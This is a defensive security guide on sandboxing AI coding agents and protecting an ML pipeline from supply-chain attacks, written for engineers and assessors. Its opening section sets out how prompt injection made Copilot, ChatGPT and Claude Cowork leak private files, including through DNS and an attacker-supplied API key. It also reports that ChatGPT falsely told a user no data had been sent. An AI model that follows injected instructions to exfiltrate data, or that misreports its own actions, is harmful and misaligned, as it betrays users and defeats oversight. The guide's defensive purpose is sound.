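EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, belongs to a class already seen in a dozen products, according to Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (2025). With these flaws, the assistant puts private data into a web address that leads to the attacker's server. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that EchoLeak exposed chat histories, documents and SharePoint files. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the security company Aim Labs reported it,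 so customers had nothing to install. Nobody has found evidence that attackers used it.

A similar leak went through DNS. ChatGPT runs Python code in a container that OpenAI had cut off from the internet, but the container could still look up domain names. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed that one malicious prompt, which a user might copy from a productivity tips website, could make ChatGPT leak later messages, text from uploaded files and its own conclusions. In a demonstration with a ChatGPT customised as a "personal doctor", the attacker's server received a patient's name and medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not.

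OpenAI had already found the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February. The Hacker News reports no evidence of malicious use. Check Point doesn't describe what the fix changed. A team's own sandbox needs the same internal-only DNS service as the training zone.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could connect only to a short allowlist of domains, but it leaked files through one of them, Anthropic's own API. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, summarises the attack, which the security company PromptArmor found in January 2026. The injected instructions included the attacker's Anthropic API key, which the agent used to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that the attack worked on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's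 most capable model, as well as on the weaker Haiku.

*Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and began updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict access to files. As described, the update limits what data an agent can take but leaves the upload route open. Closing it would require checking whose account receives an upload, as well as the site's name.

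### Setting up a disposable sandbox

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. For a coding or research agent, the procedure could be:

1. Create a new container or virtual machine for each task.
2. Before the agent starts, connect the sandbox to the internal mirror, install packages from the reviewed lock file and fetch any models by commit.
3. Disconnect the sandbox and delete any passwords that the installation needed.
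4. Copy in only the files that the task requires. Make the lock file and build settings read-only.
5. Start the agent. If it needs the network, route every connection through a proxy outside the sandbox, with an allowlist that starts empty.
6. Record the agent's commands and connections on a machine that the agent can't reach.
7. Export the agent's changes for a person to review, then delete the sandbox.

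Installing packages first lets the agent work offline afterwards, so the more open connection is closed before the agent reads untrusted text. The installed packages could still contain malware, but malware that waits until the second phase to run will have no network access and few secrets to steal.

Some tasks need a credential during the second phase, for example to read a private repository. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a credential broker, a service outside the sandbox that adds the real key to approved requests as they leave. The agent never holds the key, so a malicious instruction can't make the agent reveal it. The agent can still misuse the key through the broker, so the key should allow as little as possible, such as reading one repository.

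The agent also has to contact the model that controls it. If that model belongs to another company, the proxy has to allow that company's domain, and the files the agent reads go to that company during normal work. To prevent a leak like Cowork's, the proxy can decrypt these requests and replace any key in them with the team's own, so that uploads go to the team's account.

External logs matter because an agent's account of its own actions is poor evidence, as ChatGPT's false denial showed. The proxy's log records where data went regardless of what the agent reports. Logs can contain private text, so they need the same protection as the data.

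### Claude Code and Codex compared

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026 and OpenAI's as of June 2026. Codex can also run on OpenAI's servers, where it uses the two-phase design described above.

| | Claude Code, user's computer | Codex, user's computer | Codex cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until someone turns it on | On | A separate container |
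| Network access for commands | With the sandbox on, asks about each new domain | Off | On during setup, then off |
| Where commands can write | Working folder and a temporary folder | Working folder and temporary folders | Inside the container |

Codex's default settings are safer than Claude Code's. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex cloud deletes configured secrets before the agent phase. Claude Code's sandbox, by contrast, lets commands read nearly the whole computer by default, including files that hold passwords. Users can block those files or, on Linux, mask them. Masking gives a command a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real value only in requests to approved sites. Masking wouldn't have stopped the Cowork leak, because the attacker supplied the key.

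For a stricter setup in Claude Code, a team could put this in the project's `.claude/settings.json`:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    },
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["packages.corp.example"]
    }
  }
}
```

The second setting makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, instead of running commands unprotected. The third stops the agent from retrying a failed command outside the sandbox. The two file rules hide the user's home folder except for the project, and the last setting allows access to the internal mirror. Claude Code still asks about other domains unless the user's own settings turn on `strictAllowlist`, which blocks them.

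These rules cover only shell commands and the programs they start. Anthropic's list of exceptions includes Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages, and local servers that connect it to other software. A team that wants one boundary around everything has to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares these options.

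In Codex on a user's computer, the equivalent network settings go in `config.toml`:

```
[sandbox_workspace_write]
network_access = true

[features.network_proxy]
enabled = true
allow_local_binding = true
domains = { "packages.corp.example" = "allow" }
```

Turning on `network_access` alone would give commands unrestricted network access, so the proxy section is essential. The `allow_local_binding` line is needed because an internal mirror usually has a private address, and Codex otherwise blocks even allowlisted names that resolve to private addresses. The line also loosens that rule for other private addresses. Claude Code needs no such exception for an ordinary internal address.

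Codex cloud offers an allowlist called "Common dependencies", but it includes all of github.com, azure.com and google.com, where an attacker can easily open an account. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* warns that researchers have demonstrated data theft through domains on this list. Codex cloud can also block the request types normally used for uploads. This helps, but an attacker can still send data out in a web address, as in EchoLeak.

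Claude Code's proxy normally checks only the host name that a program gives it, and Anthropic warns that code might bypass this check by giving a false one. OpenAI likewise advises anyone who expects attacks through DNS to use a lower-level filter. Anthropic's newer documentation describes the sandbox as an incomplete boundary. It is a better guide than the earlier *Beyond permission prompts*, which said that sandboxing would leave a successful prompt injection "fully isolated".

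Both products can also ask a person before a risky action. People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them, which Anthropic gave as one reason for building the sandbox. Willison notes that Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews commands instead of a person, has become the default on several plans. The operating system enforces the sandbox even if that model makes a mistake.

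### Agents that install the wrong package

A person who copies an install command may notice a strange registry address before pressing Enter. An agent often runs the command straight away. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, measured how often agents catch a bad dependency when someone asks them to set up a project. They tested nine pairings of a model with a coding tool, and counted a success only if the agent avoided or reported the problem before installing. Adding up their results gives these totals:

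| Problem in the project's files | Caught before installation |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 runs (99%) |
| Plausible variant, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 (80%) |
| Extra registry listed in the requirements file | 25 of 90 (28%) |
| Untrusted registry at a local address | 17 of 90 (19%) |
| Version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 |

Individual results differed widely from the averages. With identical project files, Claude Opus 4.8 caught the local registry in all ten runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. A team therefore can't assume that a model that did well in one tool will do well in another. The tests date from July 2026, and newer models may do better.

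Security instructions helped only with the problem they mentioned. Telling Codex to examine names and sources raised its detection of the extra registry from 0% to 93%, but didn't help it detect vulnerable versions. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check versions raised its refusals from 2 to 10 out of 10. Bagmar and Saraf closed most of the gap with an automatic check of names, sources and versions that runs before any installation and doesn't depend on the model's memory.

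Agents also choose dependency versions somewhat worse than people do. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes on GitHub. Agents picked a version with a known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for humans. Fixing the agents' choices was more disruptive, requiring a new major version 37% of the time, compared with 13% for humans.

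*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found, more reassuringly, that agents added new dependencies in only 1.3% of their pull requests and gave a version constraint for 75% of those dependencies. But a constraint may be a loose range like those that let in LiteLLM's malware. Pull requests also don't show packages that an agent installed while experimenting but left out of its proposal, and those packages could still have stolen data.

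A lock file doesn't limit what an agent can install if the agent can rewrite it with one `uv add` command. The file should therefore be read-only in the sandbox, and new dependencies should go through the team's usual review.

### Package names that models invent

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In an attack known as slopsquatting, an attacker finds such a name by asking the model ordinary programming questions, then registers it and waits for someone to install the package.

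In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models the same set of about 40,000 programming questions and checked every package name against PyPI and npm. Depending on the model, 3.6 to 5.0% of package mentions were invented. In the 2024 study that Churilov repeated, the averages were 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The best models have therefore barely improved, though the one open model in the new test did about as well as the others. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one of those could reach users of several companies' models.

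Few of the names have become traps so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had an owner about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. If registered names come up about as often as the rest, the chance that a mention leads to a newly registered package is roughly

4% × 1.1% ≈ 0.04%, or 1 in 2,300

Most of these packages may be harmless, since researchers also reserve names to protect people. But the estimate leaves out names that attackers had used before the test. At least 23 names the models suggested had once belonged to malware that the registries later removed. An agent that installs packages all day also has many more chances to pick a malicious one than a person does.

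Churilov's models answered without tools, but an agent can look up a package. In a test of 100 tasks, TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* found that coding agents with web search invented about half as many package names. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) found the same weakness with code repositories and recommends forcing agents to search before they download anything. Searching works best before an attacker registers the invented name. After that, a check that the package exists will succeed, and a cooldown blocks the package only for the first few days.

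The problem extends to skills, which are sets of instructions and scripts an agent can load for a particular task. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) confirmed 5,669 invented skill names. Most came up in only one of the seven setups tested, but the 500 most frequent made up 57% of all invented recommendations. Invented names can also spread from one agent to others. *HalluSquatting Turns AI Hallucinations Into a Deterministic Supply Chain Attack* (Callahan, 2026) cites Aikido Security's finding that the name of a nonexistent package, react-codeshift, had reached 237 repositories through AI-written skills.

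An internal mirror prevents most of this if it holds only approved packages and doesn't fetch others on demand, because a request for an invented package name then fails. When the mirror rejects a request, the agent should report the name to a person, who can check the project's history and source repository before adding the package.

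## Applying and testing the controls on one pipeline

Suppose the company that wants a model to answer its customers' questions assigns four engineers to build it. They download an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, train an adapter for it on the support conversations, and serve the result with vLLM on a small Kubernetes cluster. They keep their code on GitHub. None of the controls are in place yet.

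### Listing inputs, secrets and destinations

The engineers can find most of their outside files by searching the repository for the lines that fetch them:

```
grep -rnE "pip install|uses:|^FROM|from_pretrained|load_dataset|index-url" .
```

The search covers notebooks and build files as well as scripts, but it misses models that a library loads by default. To find those, the engineers can run the pipeline with `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` on a machine with no saved models and note which models fail to load.

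Secrets take longer to list, because they can be in the build system's settings, in files on disk and in the permissions of each machine's cloud role. With the destinations added from recorded traffic, the inventory might look like this:

| Machine | Outside files | Secrets it needs | Destinations it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download machine | Packages, base images, the base model | A key that can only add files to the mirror | PyPI, Hugging Face, container registries |
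| Build jobs | GitHub actions, build tools | Short-lived access to the company's container registry | GitHub, the mirror, the registry |
| Training machine | Only copies from the mirror | Read access to the conversations, write access to one folder, a tracker key | The mirror, storage, the experiment tracker |
| Test jobs | Benchmark questions | A key for the outside model that grades answers | The mirror, that model's service |
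| Serving machine | Only copies from the mirror | Read access to the adapter, a login for the order database | Storage, the order database, the logging service |

The machines probably hold more secrets than they need. Comet, which makes an experiment tracker, checked its own GitHub workflows after March and found API keys that every step, including `pip install`, could read (*LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*).

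Giving each key only to the step that uses it takes a few minutes, but malicious code from another step can still get the key. If the install step plants a startup hook, the hook runs when the next step starts Python and can read that step's key. The Trivy malware also searched the memory of the program running the job. The engineers should put tests and releases in separate jobs on separate machines, so that a compromised test tool never runs on the machine that holds the registry credential.

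### The order in which to add the controls

The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *litellm supply chain attack and securing python dependencies* describes a plan with a day or two for quick improvements, including pinning with hashes. Another part of the plan takes about a week and includes running pip-audit, which checks dependencies for known vulnerabilities. The estimates below are for one engineer who already knows the company's cloud provider, and they could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

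| Order | Control | Setting up | Upkeep per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three-day cooldown on every computer and build job, with a faster route for security fixes | Half a day | A few minutes |
| 2 | Narrower credentials and separate build jobs | 2 days | A few minutes |
| 3 | Lock file with hashes; fixed commits for actions and the base model; digests for images | 3 days | 1 hour |
| 4 | Internal mirror and default-deny egress for training | 6 days, plus 3 weeks of recording traffic | 1 hour |
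| 5 | Default-deny egress for tests, builds and serving | 3 days | Half an hour |
| 6 | Signing the team's own images and refusing unsigned ones | 2 days | Half an hour |

The total is 16.5 days, or a little over three working weeks, followed by about three hours a week.

The cooldown comes first because it takes one line per computer and also protects laptops, which the cluster's firewall doesn't cover. Narrower credentials come next because they reduce the loss from any attack, including one that gets past all the other controls. Default-deny egress takes the most work. The training machine is the best place to begin, since it holds the private conversations and needs to reach only three destinations.

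Signing comes last because only these four engineers can upload images, and a poisoned package is a more likely problem for them than a replaced image. A company where fifty people can upload images should sign much earlier. If the team published its own packages, it should adopt trusted publishing in the first week to protect its users.

### Which control would have stopped which attack

In the next table, "prevented" means the attacker would have got nothing from a pipeline with that control alone. "Limited" means the control would have helped only partly or only under some conditions, and "missed" means it would have made no real difference. The ratings assume that the team made its lock file and chose its commits before the attack, that the allowlist names exact hosts and blocks everything else, and that the DNS service used with it answers only for internal names.

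| Incident | Strict pinning | Three-day cooldown | Signature checking | Default-deny egress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Prevented: the fake file's hash isn't in the lock file | Limited: the attack lasted about five days | Missed: PyPI had no attestations yet | Prevented: the malware sent its data through DNS |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Prevented: the older release stays | Prevented: each bad release lasted less than a day | Limited: the later releases had no attestation, but the first ones had valid ones | Prevented: the mining program couldn't report its work |
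| tj-actions, March 2025 | Prevented: a commit hash doesn't follow a moved tag | Missed: moving a tag creates no new release | Missed: build jobs don't check commit signatures | Prevented: the job couldn't fetch the malicious script |
| Trivy's GitHub action, March 2026 | Prevented: the genuine commit stays | Missed: the attackers moved existing tags | Missed: the forged commits had no signature, but nothing checked | Limited: the malware could still upload to the victim's GitHub account |
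| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Prevented: the older release stays | Prevented: the releases lasted 2 h 32 min | Missed: earlier releases had no attestations for comparison | Prevented: neither of the malware's domains is on the list |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Prevented: the older hash or image digest stays | Limited: it blocks the package but not an image tagged `latest` | Missed: the signature was valid | Limited: it blocks the theft, but the backdoor took new server addresses from GitHub |
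| agent-framework, November 2026 | Prevented: the older release stays | Prevented: both releases were gone within 55 minutes | Limited: it helps only if genuine releases had attestations | Prevented: the malware had one fixed destination |
| Claude Cowork demonstration, January 2026 | Missed: the attack used no package | Missed: the agent installed nothing new | Missed: nobody signs the documents an agent reads | Missed: the data left through an allowed address |

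The results for pinning depend heavily on when the team made its lock file. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook says that hashes would not have caught the March attack because the malicious version was a legitimate upload to PyPI, but this is true only for a team that updated its lock file that morning. A cooldown on new releases covers that case, so the two controls work much better together than either alone.

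Signature checking does badly partly because of which attacks are in the table. Most of these attackers got in through the publisher or tampered with files that had no signatures. If someone stole the team's registry password and replaced its serving image, a signature check would prevent the attack, but a package cooldown would not.

### Testing that the controls work

Each test that should fail needs a matching test that should succeed, because a broken network also makes an install fail. The engineers should first install the unmodified packages, start a properly signed image and connect to the mirror.

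To test the hashes, they can download the packages in the lock file, change one byte and try to install them:

```
python -m venv test-env
test-env/bin/pip download --require-hashes --no-deps \
    --only-binary :all: -r requirements.txt -d wheels/
printf 'X' | dd of=wheels/attrs-25.1.0-py3-none-any.whl \
    bs=1 count=1 conv=notrunc
test-env/bin/pip install --no-index --find-links wheels/ \
    --require-hashes --no-deps -r requirements.txt
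```

The third command replaces the file's first byte, which is a P in any ordinary wheel because wheels are zip archives. pip should stop with the hash error. The test needs a new environment because pip skips any package that is already installed, which would make it look as if pip had accepted the altered file.

This shows that pip can refuse a bad file, but not that the training job uses the strict options. To check that, someone can change one digit of a hash in the lock file on a test branch and run the normal build, which should fail. To test the cooldown, someone can ask pip for a version released the day before by its number, using `--dry-run` and `--only-binary :all:` so that pip installs nothing. pip should report that it can't find that version.

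The next test puts an unsigned image in the company's registry and tries to run it on the cluster:

```
docker pull busybox
docker tag busybox ghcr.io/myorg/signing-test:1
docker push ghcr.io/myorg/signing-test:1
kubectl run signing-test --image=ghcr.io/myorg/signing-test:1
```

With the Kyverno rule described earlier, the last command should fail with the message "image must be signed by the release workflow". If the container starts, the rule is probably still in `Audit` mode or doesn't match the image's name.

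An engineer can then sign the same image with `cosign sign`, using a test account to keep their own email address out of Sigstore's public log, and try to deploy it again. The image now has a valid signature from the wrong identity, as an attacker's image might, so the cluster should still refuse it. The engineer can test a cosign verification command in a similar way. Releasebot gives the command for LiteLLM 1.114.0-dev.1, released on 4 December 2026, which requires a signature from a workflow in the repository BerriAI/project-releaser. Changing the repository in the command to BerriAI/litellm should make the check fail.

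The egress test needs a domain that the team owns, with a DNS provider that records every query. From inside a training job, an engineer runs:

```
curl --max-time 5 \
    --resolve egress-test.example.net:443:203.0.113.7 \
    https://egress-test.example.net/
python -c "import socket; \
    socket.gethostbyname('run0412.egress-test.example.net')"
```

The `--resolve` option gives curl the server's address, so the first command tests the firewall without using DNS. The second command sends a DNS query. An error message doesn't show that the query was blocked, because the cluster's DNS service may have forwarded it outside the cluster and received the answer that no such name exists. The engineer therefore has to check the domain's query log for "run0412", and use a new label for each test because DNS services save recent answers.

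These tests are worth repeating every month and after any change to the cluster. The team should also check whether the blocked attempts raised an alert and how long someone took to read it.

### What an assessor should ask to see

An assessor can base these requests on official guidance, though it is fairly general. *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the American agency CISA and partners in other countries, tells developers to compute hashes or signatures for model files and datasets as soon as training ends. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends verifying the integrity and provenance of any outside model or dataset before use. Neither sets a cooldown length or explains how to write an allowlist,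 so the assessor has to judge those from evidence.

| Control | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning | The install command in last week's job log, and a build that failed on an altered hash | A list of versions from `pip freeze` |
| Cooldown | The setting on a laptop that the assessor picks, and the dates of the last urgent fix | A written policy |
| Signatures | The rule in `Deny` mode, the identities it accepts, its exceptions, and a refused image | A "verified" badge on a web page |
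| Egress | The allowlist with owners and review dates, recent blocked connections, and the test domain's query log | A network diagram |
| Revocation | A list of credentials with what each can reach, and the time from the last leak to revocation | A statement that staff replace keys regularly |

The assessor should also choose one running container at random and ask the engineers to trace it to its image digest, the lock file and source commit behind it, the base model's commit, and the hash of the training data. If the trace takes several hours, it will take at least as long during an attack.

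The assessor could also ask for the names of everyone who can switch the controls off. In October, LiteLLM had approval rules that would have looked good in an assessment, but the attacker disabled them with the organisation owner's token. During the visit, the assessor could ask someone to change a protected rule and see whether anyone notices.

### What to do when a bad version has run

Suppose the training job installed LiteLLM 1.107.0 on the morning of 21 October. One engineer should deal with the infected machine while another uses a computer that never had the package to start revoking credentials. If they used the infected machine to replace keys, the malware could steal the new ones.

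**1. Isolating the machine.** The first engineer uses the cloud provider's firewall to cut the machine off from the network. A new Kubernetes network policy isn't enough because it can't override existing ones. The machine should stay switched on until someone has copied its memory, disk and logs. The engineer also pauses scheduled jobs and removes the bad version from the mirror so that no other machine installs it.

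**2. Remove the startup hooks.** PyTorchKR warns users to delete the malicious files before reinstalling LiteLLM. pip is itself a Python program, so `pip install` would start the stealer again before pip had replaced anything. Running pip-audit in the same environment would do this too. The engineer should search with a tool that doesn't use Python:

```
find / -type f \( -name cook.pth -o -name cook.py \
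    -o -name sitecustomize.py -o -name litellm_init.pth \) \
    -exec ls -l {} + 2>/dev/null
```

Some systems have a harmless sitecustomize.py, so file sizes help to identify the malicious files. Singh gives the sizes of the October files, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives the size of the March file.

| File | LiteLLM version | Size in bytes |
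|---|---|---|
| cook.pth | 1.107.0 | 12 |
| cook.py | 1.107.0 | 22,252 |
| sitecustomize.py | 1.107.0 | 25,509 |
| litellm_init.pth | 1.82.8 | 34,628 |

**3. Rebuild from a known lock file.** Deleting the files doesn't stop a backdoor that is already running or remove anything it has installed, so the team should build a new machine from a lock file that predates the attack. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* also tells teams to clear every package manager's cache. The engineers should rebuild any container images made during the attack and check any adapter that the infected machine trained or stored against a hash recorded elsewhere. If there is no such hash, retraining the adapter is safest.

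The known version may soon need an update. According to PyTorchKR, LiteLLM told users to return to 1.106.2, but it also planned to disclose a vulnerability that was already fixed in its private enterprise release. Users of the public version had to check that disclosure on 27 October, six days after the attack.

**4. The engineers should revoke every credential the machine could reach**, including those outside the job's own settings. The October stealer read command histories, browser cookies, the logins of AI coding tools and the environment variables of every process it could access. Changing a password may not end a session that a stolen cookie keeps open, so staff should also sign out of all sessions. The engineers should start with credentials that can publish software or create other credentials, then revoke those for cloud roles, databases and model services.

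Creating a new key often leaves the old one working. According to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*, the independent researcher Kevin Beaumont found that some keys stolen in March still worked in August, although the affected organisation insisted it had replaced them. The team should therefore try each old key and confirm that the service rejects it. Amazon's temporary credentials have no key to delete, so the team must add a rule that refuses sessions started before a set time.

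Replacing keys one at a time is risky if the thief can still get in, as Aqua found in March. LiteLLM was stricter in October. Wang reports that LiteLLM removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was confident about, and began revoking every token for every internal system and supplier, even those it had no sign the attacker had reached. This stops work for a day or more. A small team that can't stop for that long should at least revoke all of a system's credentials at once.

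**5. Search for later use.** CircleCI's *Reminder* (2026), advice to the build service's customers after the March attack, recommends checking cloud audit logs for unexpected activity by the roles that build jobs use. The team should check from the moment of installation onward for new users, keys, workflows and repositories, which keep working after the stolen key is revoked. Unexplained charges from model providers are another sign. The team should keep alerts on the old credentials for months, since an attempt to use one shows that somebody still has a copy.

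Revocation is urgent because thieves start using credentials quickly. In October, the first known attempts to use stolen Amazon credentials came less than three hours after PyPI froze the package, and a team in California would have been asleep for part of that time.

Keys that nobody revokes can stay useful for much longer. PyPI points out that a thief can use an API token long after stealing it, even if the owner never noticed the theft. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates the malicious telnyx releases to 27 March, eight days after the attack on Trivy that exposed the token. LiteLLM's own master key was public in May, and the attacker used it to get in during October.
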